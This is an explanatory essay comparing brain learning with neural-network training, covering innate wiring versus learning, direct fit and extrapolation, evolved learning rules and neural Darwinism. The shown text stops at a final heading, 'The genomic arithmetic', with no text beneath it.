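# Is the brain's learning an explicit algorithm or opportunistic tuning, and can neural-network training reproduce it?

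## The question and the terms it needs

Human intelligence comes from natural selection, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and from the changes that experience makes to each brain within a lifetime. Researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence disagree about what natural selection produced. Some think it produced a learning procedure compact enough to write down. Others think it produced mostly inherited wiring, or a huge adjustable network that fits its surroundings without finding the rules behind them. The answer matters to engineers because artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI, also gain their abilities by gradual adjustment. How brains gained their abilities is some evidence about how far that method can go.

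### Networks, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a number called the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and sends out a number based on the total. A weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The weights, together with a threshold for each unit, determine how a network of a given design responds to any input. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador writes that a network of *N* units, each connected to every other, has *N* thresholds and *N*² weights, so a thousand units require about a million numbers.

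Nobody could choose those numbers by hand, so engineers set them by training the network. They pick an objective, a single quantity that measures how well the network is doing, such as the size of its errors on a set of labelled photographs. The training program then calculates the gradient, a list of how much the objective would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the objective.

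One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5. The input is 2, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 3. Take the squared error, (1 − 3)² = 4, as the objective. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training repeats this step many times, adjusting all the weights at once. In a network with many layers, the hard part is credit assignment, working out which connections were responsible for an error. The standard method, backpropagation, does this by passing the error backward from the output through the layers.

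Zador distinguishes three kinds of training by the data they use. In supervised learning, every example comes with its correct label. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, and the network finds regularities in them. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a reward that depends on how well the action turned out. Engineers call all three "learning", meaning that the network stores statistical regularities in its weights. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a lasting change in behaviour that results from an animal's own experience. Some disagreements about whether brains and networks learn alike arise from this difference.

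### Two loops

A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. Zador thinks that is too soon for learning alone to explain, and concludes that much of the ability must be innate. But a squirrel can't inherit knowledge of where this year's food is. Similarly, Zador says a fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees but would still have to learn where the groves are.

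The outer loop is the slow search that shapes a learner before it starts learning. In animals, this is evolution acting on genomes, which Zador describes as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. The inner loop runs inside the outer one and is the learning that happens within one lifetime or one training run. Experience changes synapses directly, while selection can change only the genome, which holds rules for growing and wiring a brain rather than a record of behaviour.

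Each loop also affects the other. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe evolution as optimising the initial state of a brain, so that it starts life with reflexes and a better capacity to learn. Learning in turn changes the course of evolution by affecting which animals survive and breed, an influence biologists call the Baldwin effect. A 2025 version of the same study, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, calls the pair "reciprocal optimization loops".

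It is less clear where training an artificial network fits in this picture. Zador argues that training has to do the work of both loops, since an untrained network inherits so little, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws the comparison differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He matches the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. No program corresponds to evolution in his scheme, because human designers do that job. The choice between the two comparisons affects later arguments. If Zador is right, comparing a network's training data with what one child sees and hears is misleading, because the child also benefits from everything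 its ancestors went through. If Byrnes is right, that comparison is closer to fair, and what matters is how good the engineers' code is.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Is the brain's learning an explicit algorithm?" can mean at least three things: whether evolution followed a plan, whether the learning rule of the inner loop (the procedure by which each connection changes) is compact enough to write down, or whether the adult brain, once experience has trained it, computes by rules. People who disagree about the answer often address one of these questions and think they have answered another.

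There is no dispute that natural selection works without a plan. The usual reference is the biologist François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), which argues against comparing natural selection to an engineer. An engineer knows in advance what the product will be, has materials and tools made for the purpose, and, if good, gets close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Jacob compares natural selection instead to a tinkerer, who has no definite project and makes something workable out of whatever is available. In one of his examples, the lung began with certain freshwater fish in stagnant, oxygen-poor pools, which took to swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the esophagus. A larger surface there was an advantage, so pouches formed and, over many generations, grew into lungs. Another example is the eye. Octopus and human eyes work in almost the same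 way, but the light-sensitive cells point toward the light in the octopus and away from it in humans, because the two lineages started from different materials.

Jacob held that selection, though it works by tinkering, gives chance variation a direction and builds complex organs over long periods. The essay's last example is the human brain, which Jacob compared to a horse cart with a jet engine added. The engine is the new neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, and the cart is an old emotional brain that the neocortex only partly controls. This example relies on a 1949 scheme by the neurologist Paul MacLean and is now mainly of historical interest, but the general point about reuse does not depend on it.

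Evolution tinkers without a plan, but the learning rule it gave the brain could still be simple. In *How machine learning is helping neuroscientists understand the brain*, the neuroscientist Daniel Bear comes close to the opposite inference, that a process with no plan must have produced a heap of improvisations. Bear reduces both evolution and machine learning to one principle, "do whatever works", applied in small steps, and expects that most features of the brain will have no tidy explanation in plain language. Yet Bear also stresses how simple the rule that adjusts a network's parameters is, and a simple rule can produce a messy result.

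An experiment at Google shows both the search without a plan and the tidy result. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved a population of short computer programs. Each program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to run after the program received the correct answer. Instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, from which the researchers deliberately excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. In the searches from scratch, every program began empty. At each cycle the system drew a few programs at random, copied the best of them, usually with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A change could insert or delete an instruction, alter one of its arguments, or randomize all the instructions in one part.

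Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion, and random search without selection failed on harder ones. Evolution nevertheless arrived at small two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On image-classification tasks it also found several techniques that human researchers use, such as averaging weights over time. The search had no built-in notion of a gradient, and the learning rule it produced fits on a page. In a last set of experiments, the researchers started the population from an existing algorithm instead, and evolution adapted it to the task. When data was scarce, it introduced something resembling dropout, which adds noise during training so that a network does not merely memorise.

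It is less clear what this result shows about brains. Real and colleagues scored each program on how well it learned, and they supplied the division into predicting and learning. Animals evolved under a much vaguer pressure, to leave offspring. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop without a plan can produce a compact learning rule, but leaves open whether evolution on Earth did. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolved rule for updating weights that beat the widely used Adam method on vision benchmarks. It is weaker evidence on this point because its search combined ingredients from methods people had already designed, so compactness was there from the start.

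The compactness of a learning rule reveals very little about the trained system. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and neither they nor anyone they know can explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs except by pointing to those weights. They attribute this gap to the information the network gains in training. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 games are possible, but nobody has found a comparable summary for Go. As of 2019, researchers had not managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers. Much of what people know is also a long list of particulars. For example, no principle would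 let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains, and that the rules of development and learning will be far easier to understand than the connections they produce. They argue by analogy, but allow that real brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. They also expect the answer to vary with the task. For example, a simple model can capture the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns, because that reflex deals with a simple part of the world.

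Training can also produce a system with a compact core. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts to get new cases right. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall as this happens, as if a shorter description had replaced the memorised list. A compact learning rule can therefore lead to an adult system that nobody can summarise or to one with a compact core, and we can only tell which by looking inside the trained system.

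### Two expectations about simplicity

The physicist Michael Nielsen describes the two broad expectations in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. One is that a few principles explain intelligence, just as Newton's law of gravitation explained the seemingly unrelated motions of planets, comets and tides. The other is that intelligence consists of many distinct mechanisms, each evolved under its own selection pressure, and so has no short explanation.

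Nielsen supports the first expectation with a calculation. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each worth two bits of information. If half of the difference concerns the brain, that makes 125 million bits, or roughly thirty times the text of the King James Bible. A coarse description of every connection in a human brain would take about half a billion times as many bits. The inputs are dated and the one-half is a guess, but the ratio is so large that moderate errors would hardly affect the conclusion that genes can specify only the broad architecture and principles of a brain, not its detailed connections. Nielsen also cites an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual orientations, messier than the usual one but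 recognisably similar, and the animals could use it to distinguish lights flashed from different directions. This suggests that different parts of the brain share some principles of learning, though Nielsen points out that the tests covered only very crude vision.

The evidence against a simple algorithm includes behaviours found in every human culture, from music to pronouns, and evidence that particular functions sit in much the same places in everyone's brain. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, concluded that intelligence comes from a large society of different processes: "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen is not persuaded, since regions that look different may still have grown from common principles, and leans toward a simple algorithm. Nielsen's main reason for leaning that way, though, is that optimists make more discoveries, which is advice about how to do research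 rather than evidence about brains.

Even so, Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. Whether that doubt still seems right depends on which of the three questions it is about. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, which gives the full procedure for training and running a GPT, the type of network behind modern chatbots, in 200 lines of Python. He described everything beyond those lines as efficiency. A thousand lines now looks like a generous limit for a learning procedure, but it was never a realistic one for the trained system. A program like Karpathy's can do nothing useful until it has been trained on data, and what it learns is stored in the weights.

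### General intelligence and the three views

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform the range of tasks that people can. Zador considers the word "general" misleading, since human abilities are themselves a specialised set. Byrnes adds that a generally intelligent system must keep learning while it works, so that what it learns in the first half of a hard problem changes how it handles the second half. A trained network with frozen weights could match people on many tasks and still not meet Byrnes's standard.

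The debate centres on three views of what evolution built into the brain. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that the brain is an adjustable model with more than 100 trillion synapses, which fits dense experience without learning the rules that generated it. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution compressed into a small genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) restates this view in terms of artificial networks. Byrnes argues that the neocortex and associated structures run a learning algorithm built on simple principles, while a separate part of the brain computes the rewards that steer it.

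These positions conflict less often than their tone suggests. Hasson and colleagues are talking mainly about the trained brain, and Byrnes mainly about the learning rule. Byrnes readily grants that a trained image classifier is "horrifically complicated", and direct fit is compatible with a short rule for doing the fitting. Zador disagrees with both about how much of an animal's competence is already in place before the inner loop begins.

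## The view that brains fit data rather than discover rules

Psychologists who study how people recognise faces or understand sentences have usually looked for a few hidden variables or rules that explain the behaviour. Hasson and colleagues think most of what brains do has no such explanation. They propose that experience tunes the strengths of synapses until behaviour works, much as training tunes the weights of an artificial network, and they call this direct fit. Each cubic millimetre of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, contains roughly 50,000 neurons, and each neuron may have some 6,000 synapses, which gives about 300 million strengths to tune.

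### Interpolation and extrapolation

The argument begins with a standard lesson from statistics, in which measurements are scattered closely around a parabola. A straight line is too simple to follow them. A curve with many adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it may swing wildly in between because it has also fitted the random errors, a failure known as overfitting. The formula for a parabola, which Hasson and colleagues call the ideal fit, needs only three adjustable numbers and works even far from the measured points, because it is the rule that generated them.

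Interpolation means predicting a new case that lies among cases already seen, while extrapolation means predicting one that lies beyond them. A learner can interpolate using only nearby examples, for instance by averaging them, but to extrapolate it needs something that remains true outside the region it has sampled. Psychologists traditionally thought interpolation too weak to explain much of human behaviour, since people seem to cope with an almost endless range of new situations after a limited number of examples. They therefore assumed that the brain relies on inborn or learned rules.

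Hasson and colleagues reply that the need for rules depends on how sparse the examples are. A network trained only on faces seen from the front has to extrapolate when it is given a profile, and it does badly. If the training set includes faces from many angles and in many kinds of light, a new profile lies among familiar examples and the network only has to interpolate. The network's design and training method can be the same in both cases. They add that a formula extrapolates well only if it still holds outside the range where it was tested, and that it often fails to hold when many variables interact in ways that change from one range to another.

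### The sine curve demonstration

To illustrate the argument, they fitted a small network to the sine function, a smooth wave that repeats every 2π (about 6.28). The network had one input unit for the position *x*, three hidden layers of 300 units each, and one output unit for the predicted height of the wave. In total it had 902 units and about 180,600 weights, although a formula with one adjustable number can describe the same curve. They trained it with ordinary backpropagation on 10,000 noisy samples of the wave between −5 and 5.

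They then tested the network on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. Between −5 and 5, it did as well as the true sine formula. Outside that range, its predictions were poor and followed no clear rule.

Another test used time instead of position. The researchers used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. They trained it on waves of between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out waves of exactly 3 and 4. Given 100 values of a wave, the network had to predict the next 100. It succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which lie inside the trained range, and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

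Hasson and colleagues then built a curve that follows the sine wave between −5 and 5 but varies arbitrarily outside that range. They retrained the original network on 30,000 points from this curve between −15 and 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points across the whole range. A learner that had discovered the sine rule and relied on it would have done worse, because no simple formula describes the curve beyond 5. Hasson and colleagues think the natural world is much more like this curve than like a pure sine wave.

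They also consider the objection that the original network did learn the sine function, at least between −5 and 5. They answer that any trace of a sine in its weights is a by-product of data that the researchers generated from a sine. By the same reasoning, when a neuroscientist varies one feature of an image and finds neurons that track it, the finding may be a by-product of the experiment's design.

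### Five conditions for success

Flexible fitting can also go badly wrong. In an experiment from 2016 that Hasson and colleagues cite, researchers shuffled the labels on a set of images at random and trained a network on the result. It memorised nearly all the labels and was useless on new images. With the correct labels, the same network again reached nearly 100 per cent on its training images, but this time it labelled new ones correctly too. Only the data had changed. The authors conclude that direct fit works under five conditions:

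1. The world must have a stable structure. People recognise a familiar face with about 97 per cent accuracy across situations and over time, which would be impossible if faces swapped features now and then.
2. The learner must sample that structure densely and widely.
3. The learner must encode the world in many dimensions, with each feature spread over many units and each unit contributing to many features. Similar things then produce similar patterns of activity, which makes interpolation possible.
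4. The objective must pick out distinctions that matter. A network could learn to sort photographs by the length of people's eyelashes as readily as by who they are, but an animal would gain little from it.
5. Something must restrain the fitting so that it does not chase noise. Engineers call this regularisation, and a common form favours smooth or sparse solutions. In animals, the authors think, the genome may impose exceptionally strong restraints of this kind.

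The paper's main full-scale example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million weights. It converts each photograph from 145,200 numbers into a point in a 128-dimensional space. Training moves pictures of the same person closer together in that space and pictures of different people farther apart. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, FaceNet scored between 95 and 99 per cent on common tests and could recognise people it had never seen. The paper predicts that the same network, trained only on Western faces, would do badly on East Asian ones, a bias that psychologists also find in people. It also predicts that training the network on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would make its performance more like a human's. Both predictions would be good tests of the view, but the paper reports no results for either.

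### Three assumptions about the mind

Hasson and colleagues argue that if direct fit is right, three assumptions that cognitive science has held since its beginnings are wrong. One is that the brain's computing resources are scarce, so it has to use compact codes designed for particular jobs. They answer that nobody understands the brain's machinery well enough to call its resources scarce, and that hundreds of millions of synapses per cubic millimetre suggest otherwise. They accept that the brain is limited by energy, wiring and the need to act coherently, since a mouth can't chew and talk at the same time.

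Another assumption, made famous by the linguist Noam Chomsky, is that the input is too poor to learn from without built-in knowledge. The authors reply that a person may see thousands of examples of many everyday categories in a year, each from thousands of viewpoints, and that a child hears several million words a year. That is still far less language than the 40 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-2, their own example of a language model (see "Why people need less data than AI systems").

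The authors also dispute the remaining assumption, that learners get too little feedback. They point out that other people supply a good deal of it by naming objects or reacting to a garbled sentence. A learner can also generate its own feedback by predicting the next word, the next moment or the result of its own movement, and then checking the prediction. GPT-2 learned only by predicting text, and networks of that kind picked up some grammar.

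### Why the network lost the wave

The sine demonstration tested small networks on one kind of problem. How far its lesson extends depends on why they failed outside the range of their training data. They failed in large part because of design choices that have little to do with fitting itself.

A unit's activation function is the fixed function that turns its total input into its output. Two classic choices are ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that, far from the training data, the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line and the output of a tanh network approaches a constant. Training on a sine wave cannot change this. If Hasson and colleagues used one of these functions,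 as their description of a standard architecture suggests, their network was bound to stop following the wave far enough outside its training range, whatever it had learned about the wave inside that range.

Ziyin and colleagues then replaced the activation function with *x* + sin²(*x*), which rises steadily with a ripple. The new network continued a sine wave beyond its data at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. This fix is unreliable. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the same training procedure often drove the frequency as high as it would go and missed the correct solution.

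The form of the input also affects how well a network extrapolates. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained identical networks on one full cycle of a sine wave, from −π to π, and tested them on the next cycle. A network that received the plain position *x* had an average error of 155.9 per cent of the wave's average distance from zero. Answering zero every time would have given an error of 100 per cent. A network that received sin *x* and cos *x* instead had an error of 0.3 per cent, although both had fitted the training data equally well. The comparison favours the second network, because one of its inputs, sin *x*, was already the answer.

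In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) gave their network less help. They wrote each position as a string of binary digits and trained an ordinary network on the first 70 per cent of the range. The network continued sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves through the remaining 30 per cent when the range held 24 or about 22.6 cycles, but was erratic at 17. With plain numbers as input, the same network could not fit even the training portion. Powell and colleagues tested a single network design on one perfectly regular signal at a time, and they do not explain why the encoding works.

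These results are consistent with direct fit in one respect, because both representations turned a problem of extrapolation into something closer to interpolation. Sine and cosine turn every position into a point on a circle, and one cycle of training data covers the whole circle, so later positions are no longer new. With binary digits, the network had seen every digit as both 0 and 1, so later positions were new combinations of familiar parts. But the difference came from the researchers' choice of representation, not from dense sampling, and an animal would have to get such a representation from inherited structure or earlier learning.

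Aguilar and colleagues also explain why data from a limited range may not reveal how a curve continues outside that range. A polynomial with terms up to *x*⁹ stays within about 1 per cent of the sine curve from −π to π, but by 3π it has climbed to about 800, while the sine curve is back at zero. If two candidate curves typically differ by ε inside the sampled range, and a learner has *n* measurements with random noise of size σ, no test on those measurements can guarantee picking the true curve with a probability above Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and a difference one hundredth the size of the noise, the limit is Φ(0.05), or 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

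More data or less noise raises that limit, so dense samples can in principle distinguish the sine rule from its rivals. Ordinary training does not take advantage of this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that training error measures agreement only within the sampled region, so it cannot distinguish a network that has found the law from one that has matched the region. Earlier training on other data can change how a model continues the samples. Aguilar and colleagues gave the plain sine data to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other data, and it continued the wave with an error of only 8.9 per cent. But it also continued data from the polynomial as a sine wave. It had acquired a prior in favour of repeating patterns, which is useful only when the underlying process repeats.

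### Whether large networks interpolate

On a line, you can easily see which points lie inside the range of the data. A photograph is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value, where "inside the range" needs a definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. If examples are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new one is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of training examples exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, which is about 50 for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

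Real images followed the same pattern. Even when the researchers kept just 30 dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, the hull of the training images contained on average only about 14 per cent of the test images for handwritten digits, 1 per cent for one collection of photographs and none for another. By this definition, successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and FaceNet, which uses 128 dimensions, presumably does too.

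Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the activity of many units may reflect only a few underlying variables. In networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs, compressing the last hidden layer from 128 numbers to eight, and sometimes to four, left accuracy intact. Most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but many common methods of projecting a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions don't preserve this. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) takes a position between them. Test photographs fall outside the hull in pixel space but not far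 outside, so the category boundaries learned inside the hull also extend to them.

Bonnasse-Gahot found, however, that closeness to a training example predicted correct answers better than membership of the hull did. Closeness is also closer to what Hasson and colleagues mean, since they describe the network as comparing new cases with old ones in a space it has learned. On this reading, their claim withstands the geometric objection, but interpolation no longer rules out the discovery of rules. A network that learned by itself to place positions on a circle would continue the sine wave forever, even though it only compared new points with nearby old ones. It would have discovered the rule during training, when it found the circle. The section "Whether blind tuning can produce algorithms" discusses whether trained networks do find this kind of structure.

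### The likeness to evolution

Hasson and colleagues rest much of their case on natural selection, which also produces solutions that work without any grasp of the problem. They set out five parallels:

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Over-production with variation: organisms sample the possible ways of fitting an environment | Over-sampling with variation: the learner samples the environment densely and widely |
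| Inheritance: genes accumulate adaptations over generations | Plasticity: circuits accumulate knowledge over a lifetime |
| A combinatorial genetic code, able to express very different organisms | A combinatorial neural code, able to express very different solutions |
| Natural selection penalises harmful variations | Objective functions reinforce useful behaviour |
| Repetition over generations | Repetition over experiences |

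Evolutionary theory uses a few principles to explain how species arise, though each species has many particular details. We accept the theory even though it cannot predict which species will exist in a million years. On this view, neuroscientists should likewise explain brains through their architecture, learning rules and objectives, and stop expecting a readable account of what the tuned synapses represent.

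The parallel between evolution and learning in the top row of the table is looser than it looks. Evolution varies the solutions, with many organisms competing at once, whereas a single network has varied experiences and adjusts one set of weights step by step. An older theory drew a closer parallel by proposing that circuits compete inside one brain.

### Neural Darwinism

Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, restated a proposal he first published in 1978. Individual brains differ in their fine wiring far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine, and he treated this variation as raw material for selection. In his account, the growth and death of cells during development produce a large stock of differing neuronal groups, each with hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. Experience then strengthens synapses in and between the groups that respond usefully and weakens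 others. Continuous two-way signalling between the brain's maps, which he called reentry, coordinates the groups. As evidence for such groups, he cited recordings from the visual cortex of cats, where neighbouring neurons oscillated together at about 40 cycles per second while a moving bar was in view.

In Edelman's theory, the brain starts with a population of ready-made circuits and selects among them, whereas direct fit tunes one very large model toward an objective. Edelman also denied that single connections store information the way weights do in artificial networks.

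Francis Crick, by then a neuroscientist, found no worthwhile analogy with natural selection in Edelman's theory. He pointed out that if the strengthening and weakening of synapses counts as selection, almost every theory of neural networks is selectionist. The evolutionary theorist Richard Michod thought the analogy was sound, with a group of neurons' rising probability of response corresponding to reproductive success. In *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) trace the disagreement to two meanings of "selection".

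In the broad meaning, selection occurs whenever things with a certain trait come to count for more. George Price expressed this in an equation:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the trait of item *i*, *wᵢ* is its fitness, meaning the factor by which its amount grows, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures whether items with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The last term covers changes in the items themselves. For example, two neuronal groups might start out equally strong, with one giving the right response (*z* = 1) and the other not (*z* = 0). If practice triples the strength of the first group and leaves the second unchanged, average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the average trait rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. This is selection in Price's sense, even though neither group copied itself.

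The narrow meaning of "Darwinian" comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who required units that multiply, pass on their characteristics and sometimes vary as they do so. Fire does not qualify because it passes on no characteristics, and mules do not qualify because they do not multiply. Neuronal groups do not multiply either, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist but not Darwinian. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that the original theory describes only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution involves many.

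Copying affects how well a process can search. A system that copies can test an altered version of a solution while keeping the original. This helps most where good solutions are rare. About 10^130 different proteins of 100 amino acids are possible, far too many to try, yet in simulations of RNA evolution a population of 10,000 molecules typically finds its target within about 100 generations. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* therefore places neural Darwinism halfway between simple hill-climbing, in which one solution improves step by step, and a true evolutionary search.

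Most replies give up the strict analogy with natural selection but keep the theory. Edelman wrote that experience works by amplifying some populations of synapses more than others, not by reproduction, and he defended "neural Darwinism" only as a metaphor. The essay *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* argues more bluntly that the theory needs a repertoire of options to choose from, but no replicator. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends Price's equation to cases in which things are only partly "parents" or "offspring", so that the same formula covers both learning from reward and natural selection. Other researchers have proposed ways that brains could make copies. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* explores how one set of neurons might copy another's pattern of connections. Fernando and colleagues also modelled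 such replicators, but acknowledged that nobody had yet identified one in a brain.

The defenders keep the word "selection" by broadening its meaning, which makes it imply less about the result. Price told a friend that his equation covers choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Fernando and colleagues point out that Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising the probability of hypotheses given evidence, has the same mathematical form as a standard equation for competing replicators. Those hypotheses can be explicit rules, so a learner that only chose among rules would resemble evolution as closely as one that had no rules.

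The parallels that Hasson and colleagues draw between evolution and learning have the same problem. Evolution has produced plenty of improvised solutions, but also enzymes that work about as fast as molecules can diffuse, a limit that an engineer could calculate. The blind program search by Real and colleagues arrived at backpropagation. The parallels are good evidence that neither evolution nor learning needs foresight, but finding out whether their products contain rules requires examining the products.

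### What the authors concede about higher thought

Hasson and colleagues think direct fit accounts for only part of the mind. They accept that people, at their best, look for the structure behind events and can extrapolate to situations unlike any they have met. People also recombine words into new sentences, invent stories and build systems of mathematics and logic. The paper assigns these abilities to what is commonly called System 2, which is more deliberate than the fast, automatic and often unconscious System 1. It attributes recognising faces, speaking, reading and driving to System 1, and therefore to direct fit. In 2020, System 2 seemed to them to be beyond direct-fit models, and they wrote that the networks of the time failed miserably at generalising across contexts. They were unsure where the boundary lay, because networks were already learning tasks such as translation and calculus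 that people had once assigned to System 2.

They object that researchers have treated System 2 as the model for everything the brain does. They insist that it can only have arisen from the same tuned synapses, but leave the explanation of how to future research. This concession limits the claim in their paper's title, because if the brain extracts compact knowledge from billions of synapses that it tuned without rules, then direct fit can produce a system that discovers and uses rules. Their case is therefore strongest for perception, skilled movement and much of everyday language, where examples are plentiful and hand-written rules have done worse than large networks.

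Even there, the authors assume that much is inherited. They grant that the retina's circuits are largely fixed, that an animal's body and brain layout constrain what it can learn, and that no brain is a blank slate. But they doubt that genes need to specify knowledge of particular domains, such as grammar or number, when a child can extract it from experience.

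## The view that inherited wiring matters more than learning

Zador thinks genes account for most of what animals can do. On his view, evolution stored behaviour in the genome as instructions for wiring the brain, and animals learn quickly because much of the wiring is right before they start learning. Hasson and colleagues, by contrast, think genes mainly limit what a brain can learn from experience.

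Engineers train image classifiers on millions of labelled examples, but children get far fewer labels. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of neural networks concluded that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience, perhaps by a method more powerful than any engineers have found. Zador accepts that such a method may exist but doubts that it explains much, because humans spend an unusually long time learning. Many other animals function well after a million seconds of life (about twelve days), or even a hundred thousand (a little over one day). A colt walks within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Skills that appear so early are hard to attribute to learning of any kind.

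### Behaviour that comes before experience

An animal that is competent within hours could still have learned something in the womb or in its first attempts. Deer mice provide a better test. Closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of very different length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig the burrows of their biological parents, so they can't have copied the design from their foster mothers.

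The fostering experiment shows that genes determine the result, but it does not show how much the animals learn through practice. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of an online series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but not the knowledge of how to sing one. It learns to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up with much the same song. A mouse could learn to dig in a similar way if it inherited a preference for a certain kind of tunnel.

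Other behaviors leave animals less opportunity to practice. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to a shape that suddenly looms overhead, which may help them escape birds of prey. A mouse that had to learn this reaction from experience would seldom survive the first attack.

Zador also describes cases in which inheritance supplies a framework and experience fills it in. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, place cells form a map of the animal's surroundings, with each cell becoming active when the animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups have a working map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest. The tendency to form the map is therefore innate, but its content is not, since the cells come to represent new places whenever the animal enters a new environment. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they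 first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

### When selection favours skill at birth

Zador uses two imaginary species to explain why evolution would favour innate skill. Species X is born with 98 per cent of its adult ability, while species Y is born with 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two are otherwise alike, X outcompetes Y because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner.

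Shuvaev and colleagues later put this reasoning into a formula. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, and *c*(*t*) the proportion of occasions on which it does the right thing. Then

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − α(1 − *c*(*t*))]

where α sets how deadly mistakes are. Suppose α is 0.1 per day, X performs at 98 per cent throughout, and Y climbs evenly from 50 to 98 per cent over 30 days. An X newborn has a 94 per cent chance of surviving the month, and a Y newborn has a 45 per cent chance. In the simulations that Shuvaev and colleagues ran, animals with high innate skill completely replaced those that had to learn everything within several dozen generations.

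The result changes if learning leads to a higher final level of skill. When the surroundings change within a lifetime, for example, a species that starts badly but learns can overtake one that starts well and doesn't. The model therefore identifies two opposing pressures but doesn't show where any real species ended up between them. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long, a gap that matters because people want to apply the theory to humans.

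### The genomic arithmetic

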